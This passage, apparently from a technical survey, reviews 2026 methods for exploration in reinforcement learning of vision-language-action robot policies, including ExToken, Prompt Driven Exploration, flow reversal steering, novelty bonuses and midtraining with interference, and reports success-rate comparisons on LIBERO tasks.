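Noise also produces less variety as training continues. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) started with a VLA model trained on a single demonstration and trained it further on LIBERO with GRPO, using a video model to measure how similar its attempts were. The similarity rose steadily during training, while success levelled off below the best achievable rate. Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely, so a policy that finds one adequate way to do a task gradually stops trying others.

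To test whether this matters, they collected 1,024 attempts per update and discarded the 512 that were most alike. The policy learned about as well from the remaining 512 as from all 1,024, and much better than from 512 ordinary attempts. Discarding attempts doesn't by itself reduce the practice needed, because the robot still has to make all 1,024.

ExToken tries to produce the variety directly. It sorts the demonstrations into six groups of similar behaviour and gives each group a label called a token. The policy learns to imitate each group when it receives that group's token. During practice, each attempt gets one token, so the robot might straighten a crumpled shirt before folding it in one attempt and smooth it after folding in another. A second network learns which token suits each starting scene.

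With the same amount of practice, ExToken averaged 98.2% on four groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.8% for ordinary GRPO. With half as many attempts per update, in the setting where Kong and colleagues compared budgets, ExToken reached 93.4% and GRPO 90.3%. ExToken keeps a policy from settling on one solution too early, which is a different problem from finding a first solution. Its tokens represent behaviours that people had already demonstrated, and Kong and colleagues report no tests on tasks that started at zero success.

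### Rewriting the instruction

A VLA model may be capable of the movements a task needs and still not use them. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to "close the microwave". It picked up a nearby mug, carried it towards the microwave and stopped. It was apparently repeating a more familiar task from its training, which was to put that mug in the microwave and close the door. Adding noise to its actions would mostly have varied how it picked up the mug. When they changed the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same policy closed the door without further training.

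Prompt Driven Exploration (PDE) searches for such instructions automatically. The reward still depends only on the original task, so an instruction doesn't have to describe the task well, or even be grammatical, as long as it leads to success. The search works as follows:

1. The robot tries the task several times with the original instruction.
2. A vision-language model looks at frames from the attempts. It writes a sentence on what the robot did under each instruction and where it failed, and proposes five new ones.
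3. The robot tries each new instruction ten times. Any instruction that leads to at least one success goes into a pool.
4. The vision-language model sees the results, including the failures, and proposes more. After ten rounds the pool is fixed.

This search doesn't change the policy's weights, and it adds only 0.4% to the number of simulator steps. On tasks where the starting policy rarely succeeded, it raised average success from 1.3% to 6.4%.

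Reinforcement learning then begins. Each attempt uses one instruction throughout, either the original or one from the pool, so an instruction from the pool changes the plan for the whole attempt. The share of attempts that use the original instruction is its recent success rate divided by 0.5, with a minimum of 5% and a maximum of 100%. For example, the original instruction gets 20% of attempts if it succeeds 10% of the time, and all of them once it succeeds half the time.

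People will give the robot the original instruction, so it must eventually succeed with that one. When an action succeeds under a rewritten instruction, PDE therefore makes the action more likely under both instructions. In a test on ten tasks, the training success rate was 59.6% with this method, 49.6% when PDE updated the policy only under the original instruction, and 45.0% when it updated only under the instruction used in each attempt.

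The feedback from failed attempts also matters. Jiang and colleagues replaced the pool with five random rewordings per task, written by a vision-language model that had not seen the robot's attempts. Before any training, the robot never succeeded on nine of the ten tasks with these rewordings.

### Denser feedback on three tasks

Jiang and colleagues compared PDE with several other ways of helping the same π₀.₅ policy. One was Robometer, the general reward model that scores progress from video. Another was a novelty bonus based on random network distillation. A third, parameter noise, makes random changes to the network's weights at the start of each attempt. They illustrate the results with three LIBERO-PRO tasks. Each cell shows the success rate before training, after 30 updates and after 120:

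| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 0 → 65.2 → 93.5% | 0 → 0 → 0% | 0 → 0 → 0% |
| Robometer | 0 → 42.3 → 97.6% | 0 → 0 → 0% | 0 → 0 → 0% |
| Novelty bonus | 0 → 0 → 6.2% | 0 → 0 → 0% | 0 → 0 → 0% |
| Parameter noise | 0 → 0 → 0% | 33.3 → 7.8 → 0% | 47.1 → 41.4 → 0% |
| PDE | 24.4 → 99.0 → 100% | 4.3 → 29.5 → 77.7% | 0 → 0 → 81.8% |

On task 1, noise was enough for the policy to succeed sometimes, and Robometer's denser reward led to a slightly better final policy after a slower start. On tasks 2 and 3, the policy never succeeded with noise, and the denser reward made no difference. A reward only scores what the policy does. If every attempt reaches for the wrong object, the highest-scoring one may just be a neater version of the same mistake, whereas a new instruction can make the policy attempt something else.

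Dense rewards can still help exploration. The Lego arm learned to stack because its reward rose with each small improvement, and a VLA model could in principle learn the same way if its attempts differed in useful ways and the reward model scored the better ones higher. The table doesn't show which of these conditions was missing on tasks 2 and 3. Robometer may have scored the attempts too coarsely, as Schroeder and colleagues found with policies that started from random behaviour, and a more accurate model might have succeeded. Jiang and colleagues picked these three tasks to illustrate three patterns, so the tasks don't show how common each pattern is.

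Learning from a sparse reward requires a first success, but finding one doesn't guarantee learning. Parameter noise produced many successes on tasks 2 and 3 before training, but all of them then disappeared. This may be because the successes came from altered versions of the network, and the updates did not transfer them to the original.

The averages over all 47 tasks that started below 10% are less dramatic:

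| Method | Average final success on 47 hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.3% |
| VLAC, a second reward model | 7.1% |
| Novelty bonus | 10.5% |
| Action noise | 13.3% |
| Robometer | 13.3% |
| Learned noise with a bonus for varied actions | 17.2% |
| PDE | 19.5% |

Neither reward model beat ordinary noise, so the result is less likely to be specific to Robometer. But PDE leads the best form of noise by only about two points, and each figure has a standard error of about five points. The results also depend on the VLA model. With π₀, an earlier model, PDE averaged 12.7% on hard tasks and action noise 12.2%. With GR00T, 49 tasks started at zero success. PDE ended above zero on 11 of them and action noise on 9, including three that PDE missed. Neither method had any success on the other 35.

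Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PDE can only bring out abilities the policy already has. No instruction will help if the policy has never learned the necessary movement. The result on task 3 should be interpreted cautiously, because PDE had no success there at the first two checkpoints. The policy may have transferred a skill from another task, since it trained on several together, or found the solution later during practice.

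On a physical arm, PPO with PDE raised average success on three tasks from 15% to 45% in 128 attempts per task, while PPO with action noise reached 20%. The starting policy had learned from 40 demonstrations of each task and succeeded 10 to 20% of the time, so this experiment tested whether PDE speeds up improvement, not whether it can find a first success.

### Starting from one steered success

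*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose a rough direction for the gripper, such as left or down, as the robot moves. The program turns this direction into a crude straight-line movement, then runs the VLA model's flow-matching steps backwards to find the random numbers that would produce roughly that movement. Running the steps forwards from those numbers produces a movement that goes in about the same direction but resembles the policy's normal behaviour. For example, a downward push over a table might become a reach for a bowl. When the robot needs precision, such as when closing its fingers on an object, the vision-language model can return control to the policy.

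Without any training, this raised the success rate by at least ten percentage points on 11 of 42 simulated tasks where the policy had succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Overall performance fell when the arm was moved directly as the vision-language model suggested.

Tang and colleagues then chose ten tasks on which the policy almost never succeeded and steering worked only 8% of the time. They used DSRL, the noise-choosing algorithm that Liang and colleagues had combined with Robometer. On its own, DSRL reached a success rate of about 30%. When given a single steered success, it improved quickly and ended with a significantly higher rate. Adding Robometer's dense reward instead of the steered success was much less effective.

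This comparison supports the one in *Prompt Driven Exploration*. One example of the right behaviour helped more than continuous scores for the wrong behaviour. The support is limited because both comparisons tested the same reward model. Tang and colleagues also ran the Robometer version with one random seed and their own method with three. Getting that one success could also take more than 50 steered attempts.

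### Rewarding novelty

Rewritten instructions and steering both rely on a second model with some information about what the robot should do, but a novelty bonus doesn't need one. Yardımcı proposes Venture, which uses such a bonus alongside the usual action noise. It applies random network distillation to the VLA model's internal representation of the camera images and instruction, and to the robot's state. To keep the robot from dropping an object just because doing so is new, Yardımcı set the bonus so that an average episode earns a tenth as much from novelty as from a success.

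The novelty signal itself worked as intended. After Yardımcı fitted it to tasks that GR00T could solve, it gave a higher novelty score to an episode of an unsolved task than to an episode of a solved one 82 to 84% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

In the first training runs, the novelty reward showed no benefit on tasks that started at zero success. GR00T practised on LIBERO-90, including the 65 tasks on which it had no success in ten episodes. On those tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 episodes with the novelty reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. There was only one run of each kind, and neither used the complete method, which also adjusts the amount of noise.

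These numbers amount to about 18 episodes per task, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. A policy that could solve a task once in 100 attempts would fail in all 18 about 83% of the time. However, Jiang and colleagues used much more practice in their experiments, and the novelty bonus also did no better than action noise there.

### Broader training data

Training on more data might make zero-success tasks rare, but nobody can record a demonstration of everything a robot might have to do. Results on LIBERO give some support to the idea that these failures come from narrow training data. The π₀.₅ policy that Tang and colleagues steered had never trained on LIBERO-90 and succeeded on about 30% of attempts there. Another version of π₀.₅, which had learned from demonstrations of those same tasks, reached 93.9%, so most of the tasks were unfamiliar rather than inherently difficult.

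A better test is whether broader data helps with tasks it doesn't include. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* that the usual demonstrations are narrow because they show competent people doing things correctly, so they contain few examples of recovering when something goes wrong. The researchers therefore had two people record each real-world demonstration. One tried to complete the task, such as packing groceries into boxes, while the other interfered, for instance by taking a packed item out. The first person had to carry on from there without starting over. In simulation, a program did the interfering.

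To measure the difference, they counted the distinct moves between locations in each dataset. In both datasets, a box of crackers appeared on the table and in each of three trays. The ordinary demonstrations included three distinct moves between these four places, and the demonstrations with interference included seven. Across all objects in simulated packing, the counts were 54 and 85 for the same number of recorded hours.

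Two copies of π₀.₅ were trained further, one on each set of demonstrations. On five long packing tasks that were in neither set, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 39.2% of the time, and the one trained on demonstrations with interference succeeded 57.6% of the time. Each policy then practised every task until it had 50 successes to copy. This took an average of 3,810 attempts per task after ordinary demonstrations and 160 after those with interference. The policy trained with interference also improved more, reaching 73.2%, while the other reached 52.0%.

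The first policy needed an average of 3,810 attempts per task to collect 50 successes, so it must have had a success rate of about 1.3% or lower on at least one task. The second policy needed only 800 attempts for all five tasks together, so it must have succeeded at least 8% of the time on every one. In this experiment, broader data turned a task that almost never succeeded into one that a robot could practise.

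Even with a planner choosing each next step, neither policy succeeded more than 16% of the time on the hardest rearrangement tasks. With the smallest amount of training data, ordinary demonstrations worked better, at 16.5% versus 6.0%.

A model that can choose the right steps for a task still needs practice in carrying them out. Kshitiz and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading general-purpose model, directly control a real two-armed robot to take apart a Lego structure. It chose sensible steps, such as holding the structure with one arm and pulling at a brick with the other, but took 88 minutes to dismantle and sort one structure. Kshitiz and colleagues leave open whether a much larger supply of ordinary demonstrations would eventually teach robots to recover from mistakes, or whether people will have to keep creating difficulties on purpose.
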